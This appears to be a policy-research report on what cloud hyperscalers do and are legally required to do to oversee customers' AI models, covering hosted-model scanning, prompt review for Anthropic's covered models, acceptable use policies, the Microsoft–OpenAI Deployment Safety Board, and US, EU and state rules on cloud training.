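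Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), its answers to an international questionnaire on AI risk, supports the narrower reading. Amazon describes applying the framework to Nova and promises to re-evaluate models before "major updates that could materially enhance model capabilities". An "update" most naturally means a new version from the model's maker, although a customer's training could also enhance a model's capabilities. The answers on risk evaluation do not mention versions that customers have trained.

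Amazon's earlier tests of Nova would not be a good substitute for testing a customer's model. For Nova Premier, Amazon brought in the firm Nemesys Insights to assess help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR to assess automated AI research. Both assessed Amazon's finished model. Amazon trains Nova on general data first, then adjusts it with example answers and human feedback, partly to make it behave as Amazon intends. A customer who starts from a version made before that stage gets a model without most of this adjustment, and then adds abilities that Amazon has not measured.

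Amazon could apply a rule like Microsoft's to customers' versions of Nova more easily than Microsoft can apply its own to other companies' models, because Amazon knows how much computation went into each Nova checkpoint and can measure how much each customer adds. With a threshold of one third, though, it would probably test very few customers' models. A company that wants a Nova model to understand its engineering documents, for example, has no reason to pay for that much training.

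### Before a model goes on sale

Most of what Microsoft has published about how it checks other developers' models before hosting them concerns security. In the post on securing models, Microsoft says it scans its "highest-visibility models" for hidden malicious code, known and unknown software vulnerabilities, back doors, and signs of tampering with the model's layers. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model that drew wide attention in early 2025, it also had experts examine the source code and attack the system to find problems before release.

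Microsoft's scans checked whether a model could damage the customer's systems or Microsoft's own. A model can pass all of them and still give excellent instructions for making a nerve agent. The experts who attacked DeepSeek R1 may have tested for that too, but the post does not mention it. Microsoft also warns that no scan can detect everything, and advises customers to rely mainly on their own trust in the developer.

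Microsoft publishes one measure of dangerous knowledge. Its comparison tables in Foundry include scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which tests what models know about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge. Microsoft presents the tables as help for customers choosing a model, not as a basis for refusing to host one.

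Amazon and Google presumably also scan the models they host for malicious code, since an infected model would threaten their data centres. Their safety frameworks do not clearly require them to test other developers' models for dangerous capabilities, so they probably rely on the developers to do that. This is more reassuring when the developer has published a safety framework, as with Claude and GPT-6 Astra, than when it has not.

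Developers use the hyperscaler's contracts to control what happens to their models. Microsoft's terms for models sold by Azure let xAI, Meta and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs each enforce certain conditions directly against Azure's customers. Black Forest Labs' conditions also apply to any modified version of its models, including a fine-tuned one. A customer who uses such a version must filter its output or review it for unlawful content, and must monitor their own users for abuse. Mistral AI forbids "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its models, which could make it harder for customers to check the models for themselves.

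Customers can also run some hosted models on machines that the hyperscaler does not supervise closely. Microsoft offers some models in its catalogue on "managed compute", its term for dedicated virtual machines whose infrastructure, it says, the customer manages. This is close to renting raw compute, except that the model comes from Microsoft's catalogue.

### Amazon's review of prompts to Claude

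Amazon reviews the use of a few Claude models more closely than anything else described here, because Anthropic requires it. In November 2025, Amazon stated in its transparency report that Bedrock did not store or review customers' prompts or the models' answers. In early June 2026, its abuse-detection page still described a fully automated process in which no human read them.

The change came with Anthropic's "covered models", which are its Mythos-class models and later ones of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, requires prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, to support Anthropic's safety work. When Amazon introduced Claude Fable 5, AWS told customers that they had to agree to share this data with Anthropic, which also required human review.

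Amazon has since taken over the review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must now choose a setting called "aws_review". Amazon then keeps their prompts and the answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them, but it does not pass them to Anthropic. Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have not agreed. A company can also forbid the setting throughout its organisation, which prevents all its employees from using these models through Bedrock.

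AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The data-retention page allows human review of any request, whereas the abuse-detection page limits it to material a classifier has flagged, with automated checks for the rest. The first page probably describes what customers permit, and the second what AWS usually does. If Amazon finds a possible violation, it may ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply.

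Some large customers have a temporary exemption under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme Amazon developed with Anthropic. AWS (2026) presents it as a way for qualifying customers to use covered models while keeping control over where their data is stored. Until 31 December 2026 Amazon stores none of these customers' prompts or answers. After that it plans to store them for automated checks, encrypted with keys the customer holds. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, Amazon keeps only flagged material, and the page mentions automated checks but no human review.

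All of this concerns the use of a finished model. A reviewer might notice that a customer was asking Claude for help with training its own model, but could not tell from the prompts how capable that model was. Still, the arrangement weakens the argument that providers can't review customers' training because cloud customers would never let them look at confidential work. Amazon required customers to accept review in order to use these models, within a few months of promising that it did not review prompts at all. Amazon had a strong commercial reason to agree to the review, because it could not have sold some of Anthropic's best models without it.

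Amazon might have similar leverage in the other direction, as a supplier of chips that Anthropic badly needs. But no published term gives Amazon the right to examine a new Claude model while Anthropic trains it on those chips. Amazon can read prompts because they pass through Bedrock, and Microsoft can test a tuned model because Azure's own software produced it. Neither condition holds when a customer rents raw compute, so neither review takes place. A customer whose data fails Azure's screening could instead rent Azure machines and train an open-weight model on the same data, without any of the checks described here.

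## Contract terms that already bind customers who train

A customer who rents raw compute still signs a contract that includes an acceptable use policy, which lists what cloud customers may not do. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all publish their policies, and none of the three mentions training AI models. The policies ban harmful uses of the cloud, so a provider that objected to a customer's training run would have to show that the run was one of those uses.

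These are standard terms. A customer as large as Anthropic or OpenAI negotiates its own contract, which may add to them or replace them.

### What the acceptable use policies ban

The August 2026 copy of Microsoft's *For Online Services*, the general terms for its cloud products, forbids Azure customers to break the law, violate other people's rights, break into computer systems or distribute malware. If a developer's unfinished model attacked another company's computers from Azure, the developer would probably breach these terms. But Microsoft could invoke them only after the attack, whereas testing checkpoints is meant to find a model's ability to attack before it is used.

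Microsoft also bans customers from using a service where its failure could kill or seriously injure people, unless they follow the rules for high-risk use. Those rules deal with what happens if Azure breaks down, for example while a hospital depends on it. The customer must design its software so that people stay reasonably safe during an outage, and must cover Microsoft's costs if someone sues. The ban does not address a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, because that model is dangerous when everything works.

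Microsoft also bans cryptocurrency mining, which is legal in most countries. A cloud contract can therefore prohibit a kind of computation without anyone having to prove that a particular customer did harm. Microsoft has a similar rule for Dev Box, its virtual workstations for programmers, where customers may not run "sustained distributed computing". A large training run would fit that description, but developers wouldn't train a frontier model on these workstations, and the rule is presumably there to protect shared capacity.

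Amazon's policy is the oldest of the three, last updated more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT (AWS, 2021). It bans using AWS for illegal activity, fraud or attacks on computer systems, or to encourage violence, terrorism "or other serious harm". The last phrase is broad, but a company that trains a model is not normally encouraging anyone to do harm, even if the model could help with it.

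When AWS decides whether a customer has broken the policy, it may consider what processes the customer has for preventing prohibited activity. Anthropic could cite its safety framework. A developer without one would have less to show, but AWS does not require a framework.

Google's policy is newer, and Google Cloud (2026) has already archived the version of 9 February 2026. The current text makes explicit that the policy also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The policy forbids customers from promoting illegal activity, including terrorism and violence that can cause death. It mentions weapons only in the extra rules for Google Maps, whose customers may not help anyone use weapons unlawfully. The rules for rented chips have no weapons clause, though the general ban on illegal activity would cover some of the same conduct.

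Since all three companies ban illegal uses, any law on training in effect becomes part of the contract. If a law required a developer to test a model and the developer trained it without the tests, the cloud provider could probably treat this as a breach and suspend the service, but only if it found out.

### Stricter terms for AI services

Customers who use a hyperscaler's AI services, such as the models it hosts, accept terms beyond those for renting its machines. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct for these services, Microsoft forbids any use that can harm "individuals, organizations, or society", which is broad enough to cover training a dangerous model. But the code probably doesn't apply when a customer only rents machines and runs its own software on them.

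The code mentions training mainly in an exception that lets customers handle material Microsoft otherwise forbids, such as violent text, if they use it to train or improve safety systems.

For commercial reasons, Microsoft's general terms bar customers from using its generative AI services to produce training data for a model that does much the same thing as one of Microsoft's own AI services. The Azure terms include exceptions, mainly for fine-tuning within Azure. A developer could follow this rule and still train a model with any dangerous ability, as long as the training data came from elsewhere.

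The terms for Azure Machine Learning, a platform on which customers train their own models, deal with the licences for Nvidia's software and for other companies' models. They include no condition about testing or safety.

Amazon's equivalent is a Responsible AI Policy, which AWS (2025) applies to its AI and machine-learning services, including other companies' models. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the UK government before that year's summit, says the policy requires customers to give information about their use of a service when AWS asks.

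This could matter for training, depending on which Amazon product the customer rents. EC2, which provides virtual machines, is hardly an AI service, even when the machines contain AI chips. SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and training models, is more plausibly one. A developer might therefore have to answer AWS's questions about a training run on SageMaker but not about the same run on EC2.

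Google's separate Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy likewise concerns how people use Google's generative AI, not what they train on the company's chips.

### Services that require a declared purpose

For some products, Microsoft already runs know-your-customer checks that cover what customers intend to do as well as who they are. It calls these products Limited Access services, and they include face recognition, custom synthetic voices and any hosted model that Microsoft chooses to restrict. The customer fills in a registration form and may use the service only for the purposes approved there. Microsoft can later ask the customer to confirm within ten business days that the information is still correct, and the customer must provide any further information Microsoft needs within 30 business days. A customer who uses the service for any other purpose may lose access without notice.

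The terms for synthetic voices go further. A customer who uses Microsoft's software to build a voice from recordings agrees that Microsoft may keep a copy of the voice and use it to investigate alleged violations. A synthetic voice is a small trained model, so this published Azure contract lets Microsoft keep and examine a model that a customer made. Microsoft is not obliged to examine it, however, and is probably worried mainly that someone will imitate a person without consent.

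Azure Capacity Blocks reserve a fixed amount of computing for between one day and six months. The hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The published terms cover advance payment, refunds and what happens when the time runs out, but do not require customers to state what the computing is for. Customers apparently do not have to declare a purpose to reserve the chips, although they must do so to clone a voice.

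Microsoft also has an unusual right to test competitors' products. A customer whose product competes with one of Microsoft's online services waives any ban on competitive testing in the customer's own terms. If the customer publishes a comparison with Microsoft's service, it must also give Microsoft access to its product on request, so that Microsoft can run and publish its own tests. Microsoft could test a rival's chatbot for dangerous abilities as well as speed. But the clause applies to products that the customer "offers", so it would not cover a checkpoint that the customer does not offer.

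### Investigation and suspension

The published policies differ in how much the host may look into, and in what it may do afterwards.

| Company | Right to investigate | Removal or suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None stated in the acceptable use policy; automated classifiers for AI services | After reasonable notice, or immediately if Microsoft believes it necessary; only as far as reasonably necessary |
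| Amazon | Any suspected violation | May disable content or resources that violate the policy |
| Google | None stated in the acceptable use policy | Suspension, termination or both, under the customer's agreement |

Amazon's contract terms give it the widest power. If a customer's content breaks the law or a material term of the contract, AWS notifies the customer, and if the content isn't removed within two business days, AWS can remove it or suspend the service. Model weights presumably count as content, so AWS could do the same with a checkpoint that broke the law or the contract. AWS may also suspend a customer whose use threatens the security of AWS or third parties, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' contracts.

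All of this depends on AWS suspecting something. In its 2023 submission, Amazon says that people can report suspicious activity on its virtual machines and storage, and that a Trust & Safety team investigates outsiders' reports. This works for spam and hacking because their victims notice and complain. Training a model normally doesn't harm outsiders while it is going on, so they have no reason to report it.

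In its 2019 subscription agreement for customers who sign up online, Microsoft used to state explicitly that it took on no obligations regarding a customer's data or use of the product, except those in the agreement or in law. This is the closest thing in the published terms to an outright denial of a duty to review training. But the agreement binds only its parties, and a negotiated contract with a large developer could set different terms.

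The same agreement limits what Microsoft may do to a customer who breaks the rules. Microsoft may suspend only the smallest necessary part of the service, and only for as long as the problem lasts. It may end the subscription if the customer has not fully dealt with the problem within 60 days, or after more than two suspensions in a year. Even a short suspension would be expensive for a developer in the middle of a training run.

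### What Microsoft learned from its own records

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer's use of Azure and disabled some of its services without reading the customer's data. In August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

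Smith wrote that Microsoft had not accessed the customer's content. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages between staff. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, because they showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services.

Microsoft could probably not have reached its conclusion from those records alone. Storage use does not show whether the files are phone calls or payrolls, and Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its customer privacy commitments. In an earlier review, published in May 2025, Microsoft had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. A host trying to act against dangerous training would have a similar problem. It could see from its invoices who had rented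 thousands of chips and for how long, but it would need a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer itself to learn what the model could do.

The case also shows how freely a host can interpret its own contract. Microsoft argued that its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its code of conduct for AI services restricts surveillance, but the August 2026 copy of its acceptable use policy does not mention it. For plain storage, Microsoft probably relied on general wording such as the ban on violating others' rights. It might interpret the same wording as forbidding a customer to train a model for making biological weapons. It would be harder to argue that the wording forbids training an ordinary frontier model, whose dangerous abilities the developer did not want and may not know about.

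Suspending a customer has limited effect if the customer can move to another cloud. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre in early August, soon after the first report, and planned to put them on AWS. A frontier developer would find it harder to move a training run at short notice, because large clusters are scarce, but the biggest developers already rent from several clouds.

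### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide duties between host and customer under what they call the shared responsibility model. In its terms for UK government buyers, AWS (2026) takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, which means protecting the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud and controls how it builds and secures its applications and data.

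How responsibility is divided between the customer and the host depends on the kind of service. A customer that rents bare machines looks after nearly everything that runs on them, including the operating system. The host takes on more when it also runs the software. For services like Azure AI, Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for "model design, tuning, and integration". In every case, the customer must set up its own AI governance, with usage rules, reviews and staff training.

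The shared responsibility model works well for deciding who is at fault when someone steals a checkpoint of a frontier model from a rented cluster. The host is at fault if the thief exploited a flaw in the software that separates customers from one another, and the developer is at fault if the thief got in through an employee's weak password. Dividing responsibility this way gives both sides a reason to do their part.

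The shared responsibility model is much less useful for dangers to people outside the contract. A finished AI model could help with an attack on a power grid even if nobody had made a security mistake. The customer would be responsible for that danger, having written the training code and chosen the data. This is a reasonable default, since the customer knows most about the AI model. But hosts divided responsibilities this way to keep customers' data safe and their services running, not to decide who should check an AI model on the public's behalf. A host could accept that duty in a contract without changing the other responsibilities.

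### The Deployment Safety Board

In its submission to the 2023 summit, Microsoft (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with OpenAI to review frontier models, with processes dating from 2021. The two companies jointly set capability thresholds, and a model that reached them had to go through a review before its first release or later deployment. Their staff documented in detail how they had found, measured and reduced the risks, with outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also included attempts to discover what the model could do. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through this process, and Microsoft then reviewed its own products separately.

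Microsoft mentions in the same passage that OpenAI was developing its models on Azure at the time. But it ties the board's review to release and deployment, and nothing in its account suggests that the board could ask for a checkpoint or stop a training run. The board could use evidence from training only once a model was nearly ready for release.

Microsoft does not state in the submission what happened if the board objected. Press accounts treat the board's approval as necessary and describe cases in which the companies went ahead without it. In June 2024 Kevin Roose, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included results from an early version and that the board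 had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the OpenAI chief executive told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

In the Indian case, the host, Microsoft, skipped the review. It was supposed to help check OpenAI's model, but it also wanted to put the model into Bing ahead of its competitors. Any hyperscaler that both reviews a customer's model and sells it would face the same temptation.

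It is unclear whether the board still exists. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that covered Microsoft's stake of about 27%, its rights to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's purchases from Azure. The announcement did not mention the board, and neither company appears to have said publicly whether the board survived that revision or the one in 2026. If it did, it would now be reviewing models that Amazon also sells through Bedrock, and there is no sign that Amazon is involved in it.

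### Information and consultation rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best public evidence about what else the large contracts contain comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

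They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, to degrees that varied by partnership. The cloud companies could also get sensitive technical and business information about the developers that others could not. They therefore had much more access to OpenAI and Anthropic than a customer on standard terms would give them.

The staff were studying competition, and their main findings do not present any of these rights as a safety measure. Some might still be useful for safety. A host that receives technical information about an upcoming model may notice that the model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a host with a right to be consulted can raise the matter. But that right does not entitle the host to see test results or to refuse.

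The staff also warned that such access could harm competition, because the hosts develop rival models. A safety review of training would need much the same information. If Amazon asked Anthropic for checkpoints, a competition authority might well want to know who at Amazon would see the results.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

A hyperscaler can put conditions on a partner when it has a strong enough reason, as Microsoft did with G42, the Emirati signatory. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, that G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, and that Brad Smith would join G42's board. The companies backed the deal with a binding agreement on developing and deploying AI securely and responsibly, which they drew up in consultation with the US and Emirati governments.

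"Development" would normally include training, so this agreement appears to cover more than the Deployment Safety Board did. But the reported conditions mostly concern security and who gets to use American technology. The New York Times reported that the US government was worried about G42's links with China, and that G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce the agreement in London courts.

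No public account of the deal mentions testing G42's models for dangerous abilities during training, but the full text does not seem to be public and may require such tests. The deal does show that a partner will accept intrusive conditions, with penalties, in return for money and advanced chips. However, two governments backed Microsoft, and the same demand might have looked very different coming from Microsoft alone.

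### The AI Access Principles

The G42 deal contrasts with the 11 AI Access Principles that Microsoft had published two months earlier. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces 11 AI Access Principles* describes them as "more aspirational than legally binding". Microsoft promised to expand its computing infrastructure for AI models large and small, let developers sell their models wherever they liked, and help them move their data if they switched to another cloud. It also promised not to use developers' data or models to train its own.

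Microsoft's promise of open access was aimed partly at regulators. The European Union and the United States were both working on rules for AI, and Microsoft wanted to show that it would not use its data centres to shut out competitors. That promise makes a safety condition awkward, because a rival refused chips over a bad test result could complain that Microsoft had broken it, and outsiders would have trouble telling a real safety concern from a pretext.

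As Redmond Channel Partner summarises them, none of Microsoft's principles makes access to infrastructure depend on how a developer tests its models. The principles do not rule out such a condition, however. They include a promise to follow Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and a promise of wide access does not have to mean access for everyone on any terms.

On the day it announced the principles, Microsoft also announced a partnership with Mistral AI, which would use Azure's supercomputers for its next large language models. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments three months later, but it is one of the signatories without a framework in METR's index.

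## What governments require of cloud companies about customers' training

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union place duties on the company that develops a model. Renting out chips does not appear to make a cloud company the developer under any of these laws, and Illinois probably takes the same approach. The US federal government has rules for cloud companies that own the chips, but they are meant to keep computing power from China and other adversaries. These rules depend mostly on who the customer is, and none requires the cloud company to find out whether a model is dangerous to the public.

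### Who counts as a developer

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

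A developer comes under the law before its model is finished, because of the word "initiated". If Anthropic starts a run of that size on AWS, Anthropic has duties from the first day, but Amazon doesn't, because Anthropic wrote the code and started the job. Coverage also depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, and when a cluster is rented, the customer is the one using it.

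The history of SB 53 weakens the argument that Amazon also trained a customer's model because the training ran on its machines. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had written an earlier bill, SB 1047, with a separate section for companies that operate large computing clusters. SB 53 has no such section, so the legislature evidently chose not to regulate those companies as hosts.

Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic make no difference either. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller, and the two companies apparently hold non-voting shares. Even if they were affiliates, the only effect would be to add their revenue to Anthropic's for the $500 million test.

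Nova Forge, which lets customers continue training Amazon's Nova models, is a harder case. Suppose Amazon uses more than 10^26 FLOP to train a checkpoint and a customer trains it a little further. Amazon is a frontier developer, but the customer probably is not, because it used far less than 10^26 FLOP itself. It is unclear whether anyone has a duty to assess what the customer's training added.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. Customers pay the cloud company for that computing power, so the test would have applied to the customer. In 2026 New York amended the act to follow California's definitions closely, including the one that depends on who trained the model or initiated its training.

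Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It probably also places its duties on developers. One sign of this is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would replace all three state laws with federal rules. The bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside reviews, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

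The FRONTIER Act would also let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The power as described is over developers, although the fastest way to carry out such an order might be to have the cloud company switch off the cluster. The bill had not reached the House floor by September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

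Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A bank that paid a laboratory to build a model and then sold it under the bank's name would be the provider. Amazon is not the provider of Claude under this definition, because it does not commission Claude from Anthropic or sell it as an Amazon model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example close to model hosting, in which a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's online repository is the provider.

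However, a cloud company can become a model's provider by selling a product that contains the model. Under the same guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider. Microsoft could become the provider of such a model by building it into an assistant for European customers, wherever the developer had trained it.

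The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. This can be well before training ends because, according to the act's preamble, providers have to reserve computing power in advance. The cloud company that took the reservation could often work this out too, but the act does not require it to tell anyone.

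### The 2024 proposal to report foreign customers' training

The US government came closest in January 2024 to making hosts report training runs. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed new duties for American companies that rent out raw computing power. The bureau runs export controls within the Commerce Department.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes the proposed rule's two main duties. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump issued in January 2021, and the training reports were based on President Biden's AI order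 of October 2023 (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, the department planned to publish the exact technical trigger separately at a later date and update it as technology advanced. The department also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

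Under the provisional test in Biden's order, a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP on a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical 16,000-chip cluster from earlier has a top speed of 1.6 × 10^19, less than a sixth of the threshold. A foreign developer could have run it for six months, passed 10^26 FLOP and still not met the test. The developer would have needed about 100,000 such chips in one data centre, and few if any clusters were that large in early 2024.

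The cloud company had 15 days to report after the transaction, or after learning that the transaction involved such training. The report was to include:

- the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip
- the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model's weights

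A host could have filled in most of this list from its own sales records, but would have had to ask the customer about security. The list did not include any safety test results.

Cloud companies might have had to report a customer's training before it began. In the Commerce Department's example, described in *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, the duty to report would have arisen when a foreign company signed an agreement to train a large model on an American cloud. The department could also have made cloud companies refuse certain customers or impose conditions on them, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*. This power was aimed at foreigners who used American clouds for cyberattacks, and would not have targeted a developer that had merely skipped its safety tests.

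Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that a company renting out raw computing often cannot see what its customers are training, and that customers rely on its promise not to look. They also argued that the checks would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to clouds outside the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of a large AI model could capture all sufficiently large models, whatever their purpose.

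The cost objection is stronger against the identity checks than against the training reports, because the checks would have applied to foreign customers in general, including very small ones. Under anything like the provisional test, the reports would have concerned a handful of customers, each paying so much that the cloud company surely knew them well already. The complaint about visibility is also less convincing for customers that large, because the cloud company could have asked them.

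President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order still appears to stand, so the department could in principle finalize the identity checks without the training reports. It does not appear to have issued a final version of either part.

A related proposal from September 2024 would have required companies to report very large computing clusters to the department, along with their own plans to train models above 10^26 FLOP. Cloud companies would not have had to report anything about the customers using their clusters. This proposal also stemmed from Biden's order, and the department does not appear to have finalized it either.

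### Export licences for rented computing power

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security treated cloud computing as outside its export rules. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to them because a company that rents out a chip does not ship it to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

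In May 2025 the bureau published guidance that limited this freedom somewhat. It warned that companies may need a licence to supply chips, and Americans to provide support, for training an AI model on behalf of a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They would need one only if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

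Microsoft might therefore need a licence to rent Azure chips to a Chinese company if it knew the company was training a model for military intelligence. If the same company trained an ordinary chatbot, the guidance would not require a licence, even if the chatbot turned out to be very good at designing pathogens. Under export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a host cannot avoid the rule just by declining to ask. But to count as knowing, the host would need some evidence of the model's intended use, and the guidance does not require it to test the model.

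A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies even when weapons or military intelligence are not involved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company that has its headquarters or a parent company in one of these countries.

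The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, citing TechCrunch.

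This limit is very low by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of top speed, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore covers many customers who could never train a frontier model. It also leaves out the American developers who train most frontier models.

Data centres abroad must check who owns and controls their customers. Chip suppliers must keep records of those checks, and if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before going ahead. Operators that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That gives them until 17 February 2027.

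The rule depends on more than the customer's nationality. Jones Day report that a licence is also needed when someone uses remote access to train models that then go to restricted companies, so a host may have to consider where a finished model will end up, even if the customer is from a friendly country. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. To rely on this exemption, a host would need to know what kind of model its customer was running.

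The rule affects Microsoft, Amazon and Google mainly through their data centres outside the United States. It covers the export of chips and their later use, so it probably does not apply to chips that never leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries".

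Lawyers disagree with the bureau about how new the restriction is. The bureau now says its rules have forbidden such rentals to Chinese companies since October 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. WilmerHale also points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

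That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the main export control law to let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips as well as for shipping them. The House passed it in January 2026 by a large majority, but WilmerHale still described it as "proposed" in mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it. If it fails, a company that challenged the November rule in court could argue that Congress had considered giving the bureau this power and had not done so.

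Congress may still act through the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were trying to add several chip measures to it, including an updated AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. This would make the restriction harder for a later administration to lift, but it would still target China.

### California's vetoed rule for computing clusters

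SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required hosts to check American customers as well as foreign ones. The requirement would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, defined as connected machines that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Microsoft, Amazon and Google would all have been covered once their clusters reached that size.

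The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". In the bill's main definition, this was a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version of a covered model could also qualify if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. The bill based the training cost on average cloud prices at the start of training, so a developer with its own data centre could not avoid the threshold by claiming lower costs.

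For each such customer, the operator needed written procedures to do the following:

1. Establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what business purpose it had for using the cluster.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Check this information again before each further use, if the customer repeatedly rented that much computing power.
4. Record the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the cluster, with the date and time of each access.
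5. Keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.
6. Be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

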